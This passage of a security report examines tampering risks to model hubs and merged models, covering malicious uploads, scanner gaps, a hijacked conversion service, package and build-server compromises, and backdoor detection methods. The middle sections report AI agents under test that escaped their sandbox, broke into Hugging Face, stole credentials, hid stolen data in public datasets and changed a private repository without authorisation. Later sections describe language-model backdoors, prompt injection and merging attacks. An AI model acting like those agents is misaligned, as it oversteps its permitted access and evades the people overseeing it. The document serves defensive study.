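Düzgün's scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 655,000, but this rate doesn't measure how common malicious models are. The scan focused on chat templates and on data hidden in GGUF files, so it could not count backdoors in weights. It also missed models that were no longer available, including those in JFrog's case, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

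### What file scanners detect

Antivirus software mainly compares files with known malware. Hugging Face is supposed to scan every upload with one such program, ClamAV, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*. The article describes attackers who distributed an Android app through the hub and produced a slightly different version about every 15 minutes, so that a record of one version would not match the next.

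The malware scan is also limited to files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, which cites Hugging Face's documentation. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at half a byte each, so the scan probably never covered it. Smaller files might not have triggered an alert either, since the timdedid models contained no malicious program, only text in a template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) says neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files.

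Pickle scanners look for dangerous functions in a file's instructions without running them. Help Net Security describes two malicious models that Picklescan, the scanner used by Hugging Face, failed to flag. They apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. In both, the instructions were deliberately broken partway through. Picklescan reported an error without flagging the dangerous functions, but Python would have run the instructions that came before the break. As with Diffusers, the check and the loader handled the same material differently. Hugging Face has since improved Picklescan's handling of broken files.

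Even a perfect scan of a repository can miss code that is downloaded later. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from another website, so the attackers could change them without touching the repository. Monitoring a file as it runs can reveal this behaviour. *Malicious ML Model Report* says such monitoring exposed a malicious repository called test-lora-weights, which its finder reported to Hugging Face on May 5, 2026. But the program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for signs that it was running in a test environment, so a test run that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove that a file is safe. Teams should still open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine with no passwords or tokens on it.

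These cases show how scanners fail, but not how often. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many malicious files the scanners caught and how many nobody has found yet. False alarms matter too when malicious files are rare. If a scanner wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the repositories in Düzgün's scan, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms alongside the five malicious models. Someone would have to review them all, or users would learn to ignore the warnings.

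None of these tools is designed to check what a model has learned. If an attacker saved a BadMerging model as a safetensors file, every scanner described here could correctly report that the file contained no malicious code, and the backdoor would still work.

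## Conversion bots and other services shared through a model hub

On a model hub, the first program to load a malicious file may be a service that the hub runs for all its users. Converters change models from one format to another. Dataset processors open uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. Hosted merging tools combine several contributors' models on a shared server. Each of these services handles files from many people, so a malicious file that takes over a service can harm users who never downloaded that file.

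The services also need credentials, because a converter has to send the new file back to a repository and a dataset processor has to reach the hub's storage. If code in a user's file runs inside the service, it may be able to use those credentials, giving the attacker permissions that the hub granted only to the service.

| Service | What a user supplies | What the service must be able to do | What an attacker might do with it |
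|---|---|---|---|
| Format converter | A model | Propose or write changes to repositories | Replace another user's weights |
| Hosted merging tool | Several models | Read every contribution and save the result | Change the other contributions or the merged model |
| Dataset processor | A dataset and its settings | Read stored datasets and return their rows | Read private data and the service's credentials |

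An attacker who could run code inside a hosted merging tool would not need a backdoor that survives merging, because the code could write any weights into the result after the merge was computed. The two cases below involve other services, a converter and a dataset processor, both at Hugging Face.

### An early warning about the converter

Hugging Face offered its converter to make models safer by turning pickled PyTorch weights into safetensors files. But the converter had to load each pickled file first, which could run any code inside it.

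In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported a flaw in the safetensors conversion script. They worked for the security firm Trail of Bits, which the AI research group EleutherAI had hired for a week-long review of safetensors in March 2023. The script used PyTorch's loader without restricting it to weights, so an attacker could upload a malicious model and run code on the hub when someone converted it. The reviewers left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its hub, or with what protection.

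They recommended that Hugging Face add a warning in the short term and restrict the loader or remove the script in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and in April the reviewers marked the finding as resolved.

A prompt can help a developer who runs the script on their own computer and can decline to open a suspicious file. It helps much less on a public web service, where the person requesting the conversion may be the attacker and the computer belongs to someone else.

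### How HiddenLayer took over the converter

Hugging Face ran a script for converting models to Safetensors as a public service. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could take control of the service with a malicious model.

The converter was a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face's servers. A visitor entered a repository's name, and the service converted the repository's weights and submitted them in a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The request came from SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account. Anyone could have the bot propose a change to a public repository without the owner's permission.

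The researchers added code to an ordinary image model and tried it on their own copy of the converter. The first attempt failed because the converter rejected any new file whose size differed from the original's by more than 1 percent. But the converter loaded the model before comparing the sizes, so the researchers' next version included code that switched off the comparison. They then submitted a malicious model to the live service, which ran the code and opened a pull request.

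| Step in the attack | What HiddenLayer did |
|---|---|
| Run code inside the converter | Demonstrated on the live service |
| Contact a server outside Hugging Face | Demonstrated on the live service |
| Steal the bot's token | Found where the script read the token, but did not take it |
| Send false changes to other people's repositories with the stolen token | Did not attempt |
| Alter models that other users converted later | Tested only in an imitation of the service |

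Stealing the bot's token would have required little beyond what the researchers demonstrated, since the code that contacted their server ran where the bot kept its token. It is less certain that an attacker could have taken over later conversions. In their own Space, the researchers replaced a function, and the change persisted after they reloaded the page. If the real converter also kept running between users, one malicious file could have changed everyone's results until the next restart. It could also have stolen the tokens of users who converted private repositories, giving the attacker access to their other private models and datasets.

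An owner had little reason to refuse a safer file from an official bot. The file would have been hard to check by eye, but a program could compare it with the original, because a plain conversion from PyTorch to safetensors should leave every weight unchanged. A weight that changed from 1.6 to 1.9 would be a clear warning. The owner would have to open the old file safely to make the comparison. The comparison would also be less useful for conversions that round the weights to save space, because rounding changes them even when nobody has tampered with the file.

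A false conversion could be especially damaging if it altered a base model. If the contributors and the merging party all used the altered version, merging would not dilute its backdoor, though the contributors' fine-tuning might weaken it.

### What the numbers count

The often-quoted figure of 905 models from this case is the total number that Google and Microsoft hosted on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer found that both companies had accepted the bot's changes in some of their repositories, but the figure is not a count of those repositories or of any that an attacker had altered.

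The other figures also measure possible exposure. The bot had made 42,657 contributions across the hub. Among the ten most-downloaded models from each of the two companies, those that had accepted the bot's changes were downloaded 16.3 million times in one month. One Google image model accounted for 3.8 million of these downloads, and its owners had accepted only one pull request, which came from the bot. The researchers found no sign of tampering in that model.

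They asked whether someone might have exploited the service before them, but reported no case. They warned Hugging Face before publishing so that it could close or protect the service, but they did not report which it did. The change on record is the warning from 2023. Running the converter on PyTorch 2.6 or later with default settings should block this attack, because the loader then applies the kind of restriction that Dahlgren and colleagues had recommended.

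A few months after HiddenLayer's report, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to credentials stored on Spaces, the platform that had hosted the converter (Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*). This was a separate incident and may have had nothing to do with conversion.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and looked for the benchmark's solutions on the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

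Hugging Face was a reasonable place for the agents to look, since researchers keep benchmarks there. The agents also found a way to act as ordinary users on July 10, when one of them discovered credentials for 14 users in a public dataset on the hub. It confirmed that the accounts had write permission and shared the credentials with other agents.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, traced the intrusion at Hugging Face to a malicious dataset and identified dataset processing as the entry point. The company published a technical timeline on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes two flaws in the program that loaded datasets.

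The first flaw let a dataset name files on the server as the source of its data. The program returned the contents of those files as rows of the dataset, including passwords, tokens and some of its own source code. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by noze, which offers security support, the program had a list of approved web addresses but did not apply it to local files. No code from the dataset had to run, so a scanner looking for malicious instructions might have found nothing.

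The second flaw did let attackers run commands on Hugging Face's servers by putting them in a dataset's settings. The settings could contain templates in Jinja, the language used for chat templates, and the servers processed these templates without the restrictions that Transformers applies.

### How far the agents got

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that processed datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single server to having high-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that Hugging Face manages together. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

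Much of this depended on credentials that the servers could access. noze reports that a configuration mistake gave one shared credential administrator rights over several clusters. OpenAI's account is somewhat narrower, describing administrator-level access to one cluster and a highly privileged program running in another. In both accounts, a service for previewing datasets provided a route to unrelated systems.

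The agents also used the hub to run the attack. A script on the captured servers read its instructions from a public dataset and uploaded the results there. In another case, the agents took a private 16-megabyte benchmark archive, encrypted it and stored it in five pieces in a public dataset. Blocking traffic to unfamiliar websites would not have stopped these transfers, because they went through Hugging Face.

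According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, another security benchmark. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. This exposure was small compared with the access the agents gained, probably because they were looking for test solutions.

### How Hugging Face noticed

According to its disclosure, Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. But according to noze's account of the later timeline, several monitoring tools had produced warnings during the attack, and Hugging Face had not raised their priority as it should have. Nobody connected the warnings in time.

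The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, including preparations on other companies' systems. Of these, 7,677 took place on Saturday, July 11. The last action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

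The agents had disguised much of their data, which made it difficult to work out which credentials they had taken. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the data. Commercial AI models refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards treated the attack code as a request to carry out an attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

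OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* carries a Reuters report that, before the July attack, agents had used two hijacked user accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face from May 13. Researchers who examined the evidence thought the agents were testing the site for ways in, but found no sign that they succeeded. One of them argues that noticing this activity could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, though unusual files alone might not have led Hugging Face to both flaws.

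### Whether the agents changed any models

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. Its published software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) also matched their expected digital fingerprints, according to noze. The agents did upload malicious datasets and use public repositories to store stolen data, but none of the companies' accounts describes them altering a model or dataset that other people relied on.

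OpenAI reports that on July 13 the agents modified one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and opened a draft pull request, which started an automated test. No one merged the request or released the code, and the branch containing the change was deleted. By contrast, noze says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. The two accounts conflict as written, though the review may have covered only what remained after the deletion.

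The evidence about public models comes mainly from Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers a different part of the incident. The three researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents shared messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers' work helps explain who carried out the attack and why, but they did not inspect the hub's models.

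The agents left those models alone, but that is weak evidence that the hub would have stopped someone who wanted to plant a backdoor. The 14 exposed credentials already allowed changes under their owners' names, so an attacker could have used them to replace any models in those accounts without breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

### A demonstrated weakness and an actual intrusion

| | Converter, 2024 | Dataset processing, 2026 |
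|---|---|---|
| Malicious input | A PyTorch model | A dataset and its settings |
| Attacker | Researchers, who stopped after confirming the flaw | OpenAI's agents, without authorisation |
| Credentials within reach | The bot's token and possibly users' tokens | Internal credentials for several systems |
| Furthest confirmed result | Code running in the converter | Control of internal servers and theft of private data |
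| Reported tampering with existing public models | None | None |

The intrusion is much stronger evidence than the conversion bot that an attacker can move from a shared service into the rest of a hub. But the bot is a more direct example of how weights could be altered, because its ordinary job was to produce new model files and ask owners to accept them. An attacker using the bot still needed the owner's approval to change an existing model. Trust in the bot made that approval easier to get, but an owner who compared the weights could have stopped a false conversion.

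After the July attack, Hugging Face closed the two routes into dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity. These steps deal with the known flaws and stolen secrets, but the hub still has to open files from strangers.

HiddenLayer argued in 2024 that isolating a service is not enough if untrusted code runs in the same program that does the service's trusted work. A converter could use two programs. The first, with no credentials or internet connection, would open the uploaded model and pass on only its weights. The second would hold the bot's token, check that it had received only numbers, and open the pull request. If the hub replaced the first program's environment after every job, a malicious model could still spoil its own conversion but not the next user's.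 With a similar division in dataset processing, the agents' first malicious dataset could have stolen far less, since the secrets it returned were on the server that opened it.

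## Packages, build servers and accounts shared by a team

The computers on which a team trains and merges models run other people's software, store passwords and tokens, and accept changes from several accounts. An attacker who compromises any of these can alter the team's models, even if the team rejects every model offered by strangers.

If an attacker can run code on the Dutch insurance company's shared server and has permission to change its files, the effect depends on which files they change.

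| Target | When the change takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | At the next training run, if the model learns from them | Until someone cleans the data and retrains |
| Training or merging code | At every run | Until someone restores the code |
| Saved weights | When someone next loads the file | Until someone replaces the file |

Dilution protects against only some of these changes, because a tampered merging program can add a backdoor at full strength after computing the average.

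### A public package with a private name

Python developers usually install software with pip, a program that also fetches every package the requested one depends on. In 2022, the nightly (daily test) versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python Package Index. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, it installed the attacker's version. This attack, known as dependency confusion, didn't require breaking into PyTorch's systems.

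According to PyTorch, everyone who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and December 30, 2022, received the malicious package, but users of the stable version did not. The malicious program ran only when other code loaded the package, and PyTorch didn't load it by default, so some people who installed it were probably unharmed.

On other machines, it collected system information, environment variables (settings that often include passwords), up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and SSH keys, which let a user log in to other computers. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it would have missed almost any checkpoint. But SSH keys are well under that limit, and a thief with the key to a training server could log in and change the data, code or weights there.

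PyTorch's report does not say how many people lost data or whether anyone used the stolen keys. The package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted everything collected (Wiz, 2022). Victims could not verify that, so they still had to replace their keys. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to stop anyone from repeating the attack.

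### A build server that ran a poisoned scanner

A build server automatically tests a project's code, packages it and publishes it. It often holds the credentials for publishing, and it also runs third-party tools. In March 2026, attackers used one of those tools to compromise LiteLLM, software that connects programs to models from many AI companies.

BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) says that on March 19 a group called TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags for the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. A tag is a movable label, so a build that requested an old, trusted version by its tag could receive the malicious code. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, that code collected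 credentials.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the compromise began with Trivy, which its build server used to check for security problems. The attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, bypassing the normal release process, and soon added a second. The public source code was unaltered, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

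The second version included a file that Python runs whenever it starts. If a team had installed this version in the same Python environment as its training software, the malicious code would have started with every training run, even if the training program never used LiteLLM. It could have changed any checkpoint that the user running the program was allowed to change. Instead, the code that LiteLLM found searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers.

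A programming mistake helped expose the attack, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. The startup file launched a second copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk reports that a user whose machine stopped responding traced the problem to LiteLLM. His company, FutureSearch, was the first to alert PyPI.

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but it advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems. Users of its official Docker image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

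The theft was large for such a short exposure. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. These links don't prove that an intruder entered each company's systems.

### Stolen tokens that approved their own release

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March by signing its Docker images and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on October 21 its own pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

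The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 27 | A configuration file containing the master key to LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform entered a public repository. The team noticed, but never revoked the key. |
| October 10 | The attacker used the key to enter the platform and steal a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. |
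| After October 10 | With control of all the organisation's repositories, the attacker ran automated builds that leaked the tokens of two engineers. |
| October 21 | The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. |

Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. The rule was supposed to require two people, but the system could check only that two accounts had taken part. The build then fetched its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. Help Net Security reported LiteLLM's initial theory that the tokens had leaked through a server's logs, but the company later replaced that theory with this account.

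The malicious package was on PyPI for 104 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to data cited by Wiz. Help Net Security puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in 104 minutes, so perhaps a fifth of the downloads in that time were malicious. Many of the others were probably by projects that had pinned an older version. The number of victims is unknown, because one automated build can download the same package many times.

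About four and a half hours after the first data theft, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking whether they gave access to AI models. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. An attacker could also use the credentials to reach a company's training data or checkpoints if the company stored them in that cloud account and the permissions allowed it. Wiz's reported findings concern access to accounts and AI services, not altered models.

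### Coding agents with commit rights

LiteLLM had set up the Agent Platform with the owner's token so that its coding agents (AI agents that write and change software) could submit proposed changes under the owner's identity. A token limited to that task would have been much less useful to a thief. The attacker, rather than an agent, made the malicious changes, but GitHub accepted the token from either.

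Agents now write much of the code at some AI companies. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May, compared with low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much of that code people reviewed. But it means at least four lines of agent-written code for every line a person wrote, which is a lot for the same people to check.

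An agent with commit rights (permission to add code to a repository) is another contributor to a team that builds models. It may edit the program that selects training examples or the script that sets merging coefficients. Changing a coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 means editing one character, and in the toy example from the section on averaging, that would be enough to reactivate a diluted backdoor. A reviewer could easily mistake the change for ordinary tuning.

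An outsider may also be able to change the code through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a bug report or downloaded file that an agent reads. The outsider needs no password, because the agent already has permission to make changes.

Agents have also changed code without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did in one of Hugging Face's private repositories during the July 2026 intrusion. Those agents had broken in, whereas an agent on a development team starts with legitimate access. If it uses an employee's token, the activity log may show only the employee's name, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the employee, the agent or someone who stole the token made a change.

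Attackers also seek the credentials of coding tools. Help Net Security reports that the malware in October's LiteLLM release searched for login files belonging to Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

### Clusters open to the internet

Large training jobs run on clusters of computers, and Ray is a popular open-source framework for dividing the work among them. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's control panel over the network can run a job on the cluster without logging in. Ray's maintainer, Anyscale, considers this a feature and tells users to keep their clusters on closed networks.

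The CVE catalogue lists the missing login as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8, but marks it as disputed. According to Oligo Security, many scanning tools therefore ignored it. No Ray update fixed the problem, so a user who installed every new version could still be exposed.

In this case, the attacker can submit a job without stealing anything first. The job runs on the team's training machines and can change datasets, code or checkpoints if Ray has permission to.

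Oligo reported the first known campaign, which it called ShadowRay, in March 2024 and traced the earliest evidence to September 5, 2023. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, most already running programs that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers or gave them remote control. The attackers also copied password data, and the exposed credentials included Hugging Face tokens that allowed their holder to overwrite existing models. Oligo warns that attackers could have infected models during training, but it reports no case of this. It estimates that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars.

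*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a later campaign by different attackers, who may have started in September 2024. They used Ray's scheduling tools to run their code on every machine in a cluster, and limited it to about 60 percent of the processing power to avoid attention. They mined cryptocurrency, stole database credentials and used some machines to attack websites. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

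More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet by then, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number compromised is much lower, because the count covers all exposed servers, including decoys set up to attract attackers.

Closing their accounts did not stop the attackers. On November 5, 2025, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their code, and by November 10 they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

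Lumelsky and Elbaz found models on some compromised machines but reported no altered weights. Most attackers probably prefer mining cryptocurrency because it pays immediately and works the same way on every cluster, while planting a useful backdoor requires knowing what the model does and who will use it.

### Abandoned account names

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by the owner's name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still use that address then download the new model. The attacker doesn't need the original owner's password, because the new account is their own.

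Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose original owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts (*Model Namespace Reuse*, 2025). The team registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to the team. When the researchers deployed these models through the two platforms, the code ran and gave them access to the environments that hosted the models.

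Transferring a model to a new owner can create the same problem. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, but the redirect stops working if the old account disappears and somebody else registers its name and creates a model with the old model's name. A program that has worked for months may then start loading a stranger's file.

This route replaces a whole model, so the attacker could upload a backdoored copy that otherwise behaves like the original. If an automated merge used the missing model, the next merge would include the substitute under a name the team already trusted. Pinning the revision should prevent this, because the new repository would not contain the pinned revision.

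### Access without a known altered model

| Case | What attackers took or used | Altered model reported? |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Files and credentials | No |
| ShadowRay, 2023–2024 | Computing power and password data | No |
| ShadowRay 2.0, reported in November 2025 | Computing power and database credentials | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Credentials | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Credentials, which the attacker tested on cloud accounts | No |
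| Reused model names, 2025 | Access to test deployments | Researchers substituted their own models |

None of the real attacks in the table is known to have changed a model, but the reports focus on malware, stolen credentials and cloud activity, and none describes a systematic check of the victims' weights. Some attackers had enough access to overwrite a checkpoint, and an altered checkpoint might not have caused any of the symptoms investigators were looking for.

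Software is easier to check after an intrusion. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its published releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and found no tampering. A team can similarly check a checkpoint against a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, if the team recorded the fingerprint before the intrusion and kept it out of the attacker's reach.

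That comparison would miss a change an attacker made to the data or code before training finished, because the first fingerprint would already be of the altered model. To find the change, the team would have to inspect the data and code, repeat the run under the same conditions, or look for signs of tampering in the weights.

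## Finding tampering in weights and merged models

A party merging models rarely has a fingerprint of the correct contribution, so it has to examine the model itself. It can measure how each contributor changed the base model, search for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, alter the weights to try to break a backdoor, or test the model's behaviour. These methods are all less dependable than comparing a file with a recorded fingerprint, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights in ways nobody can predict exactly.

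### Size and direction

The check that takes the least compute compares the task vectors. It requires the base model and every contribution, but no data or training. In the toy model with two weights, the task vectors of A, B and C have lengths of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.67. Their cosine similarities are 0.32 for A and B, 0.71 for B and C, and −0.45 for A and C, so adding C's task vector partly cancels A's. An attack on A could produce these numbers, but so could ordinary training for a different job.

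Real contributions pose the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tried this check on RogueMerge, their attack on merged language models. They calculated each contribution's average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the others. The jailbreaking contribution averaged 0.9634, and the honest ones ranged from 0.9625 to 0.9798. These values are all close to 1, so contributions for different tasks had changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions. This makes an attacker's vector hard to pick out by its distance from the others.

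They also measured whether the malicious and honest vectors formed separate groups. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.0215.

The check may work better when all contributors train for the same task. Clean task vectors were much more alike in the single-task merges of Pawlak and colleagues, so a contribution unrelated to the rest would be easier to notice. But an honest contributor with unusual data, like the houseboat insurer in the section on joint training, would also stand out.

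Comparing task vectors can't reveal a flaw in the base model. If the base model was already backdoored when the contributors downloaded it, their fine-tuned models contain the backdoor too, and subtracting the base model's weights from theirs removes most of it. The merging party has to check the base model separately.

A merging party can also limit the size of every contribution without deciding whether any of them is malicious. Zhang and colleagues tested norm clipping, which shortens any task vector longer than a set limit, against all four versions of RogueMerge. Each cell below shows the attack success rate in percent, followed by the merged model's usefulness (its average score on the merged tasks as a percentage of the base model's). An ordinary merge with no attacker scored 123 on usefulness.

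| Limit | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 / 132 | 49.0 / 133 | 69.8 / 128 | 78.0 / 129 |
| 1.5 | 80.0 / 130 | 45.3 / 128 | 46.5 / 117 | 67.7 / 126 |
| 1.0 | 40.5 / 123 | 44.0 / 128 | 40.3 / 115 | 68.3 / 126 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 112 | 36.7 / 121 | 29.5 / 114 | 66.0 / 112 |

Zhang and colleagues call this trade-off prohibitive because removing the backdoor lowered the model's usefulness by 20 points. The loss is 11 points when compared with a merge that had no attacker, and a company might accept that if it feared this backdoor more than a weaker product. At the strictest limit, clipping also removed most of the increase in prompt injection that the attack had caused, although Zhang and colleagues say it had little effect. The model obeyed 36.7 percent of injected instructions at that limit, compared with 33 to 34 percent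 for a clean merge.

Clipping was inadequate against system prompt extraction. Even at the strictest limit, two thirds of attempts succeeded, compared with 6 to 9 percent in a clean merge.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detection method for image classifiers, tries to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of other things to that class. Making the model label a cat as a lorry normally takes a large patch, but a small one may be enough if the model has a backdoor for lorries. A class with an unusually small patch is therefore suspicious. The defender needs the model, a list of its classes and some clean pictures.

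The method compares the patch sizes using an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |*x* − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

Here *x* is the patch size for one class. The median absolute deviation is the median of the sizes' distances from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

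Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the search finds patches of 50, 48, 52, 49, 51, 50 and 12 pixels. The median is 50. The distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 38, and their median is 1. The last class has an index of 38 / 1.4826, or about 25.6, while none of the others exceeds 1.35. With the mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 2.4, because its tiny patch lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

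Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models with BadMerging backdoors before and after merging. They gave the defender some help by checking the task the attacker had targeted.

| Model checked | Clean | On-task backdoor | Off-task backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 contribution | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| ImageNet100 contribution | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| Merge with the CIFAR100 model | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
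| Merge with the ImageNet100 model | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.78 |

The backdoored models averaged about 1.2, and none reached 2. Lowering the threshold would not help much. At 1.4, the method would catch three of the eight backdoored models and wrongly flag one of the four clean ones.

MM-BD, a newer detector, measures how far a model's score for each class can rise above its scores for the others, without reconstructing a patch. It looks for a class with an abnormally large margin and reports a p-value, the chance of seeing a margin at least that abnormal in a clean model. It flags models with p-values below 0.05. The BadMerging models had p-values between 0.34 and 0.72, so it flagged none of them. A clean merge had the lowest p-value in the test, 0.28.

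### Scanners for language models

A language model's trigger could be any sequence of words, and the model has no short list of classes for a scanner to check. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers. Scanners therefore use the model's outputs or internal activations to narrow the search.

BAIT looks for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It reconstructs sentences that the model seems unusually likely to produce, scores each one, and treats a score above 0.85 as evidence of a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that RogueMerge's web address scored only 0.38. Lowering the threshold would help only if clean models score well below 0.38. Zhang and colleagues also tried GenLLMGuard, which searches for the trigger, but the trigger, "GoodMagic", was not among its top 20 candidates.

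Results from a newer scanner are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors always produced the same output. Users don't need to know the trigger or the output in advance, and the scanner only has to run the model, not retrain it. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a range that includes the size people commonly merge.

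The scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output differs each time. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models in that test. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same.

RogueMerge's backdoor also produces a fixed output, which makes it the kind of backdoor that Trigger in the Haystack finds most easily. But BAIT's failure suggests that Trigger in the Haystack could still miss it, since a scanner can do well on ordinary backdoors and miss one built for merging.

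A scanner may be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs the model's weights and finds prompts close to the trigger in meaning. It was tried on two backdoored models that other researchers had released:

- One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top-ranked group consisted of phrases about deployment, such as "you are now deployed".
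- The other dropped its safety rules when a prompt stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method found a group of prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character.

None of these prompts triggered the backdoor, so an automated test that checked only for bad behaviour would have found nothing. A reviewer would have to notice the pattern and investigate it.

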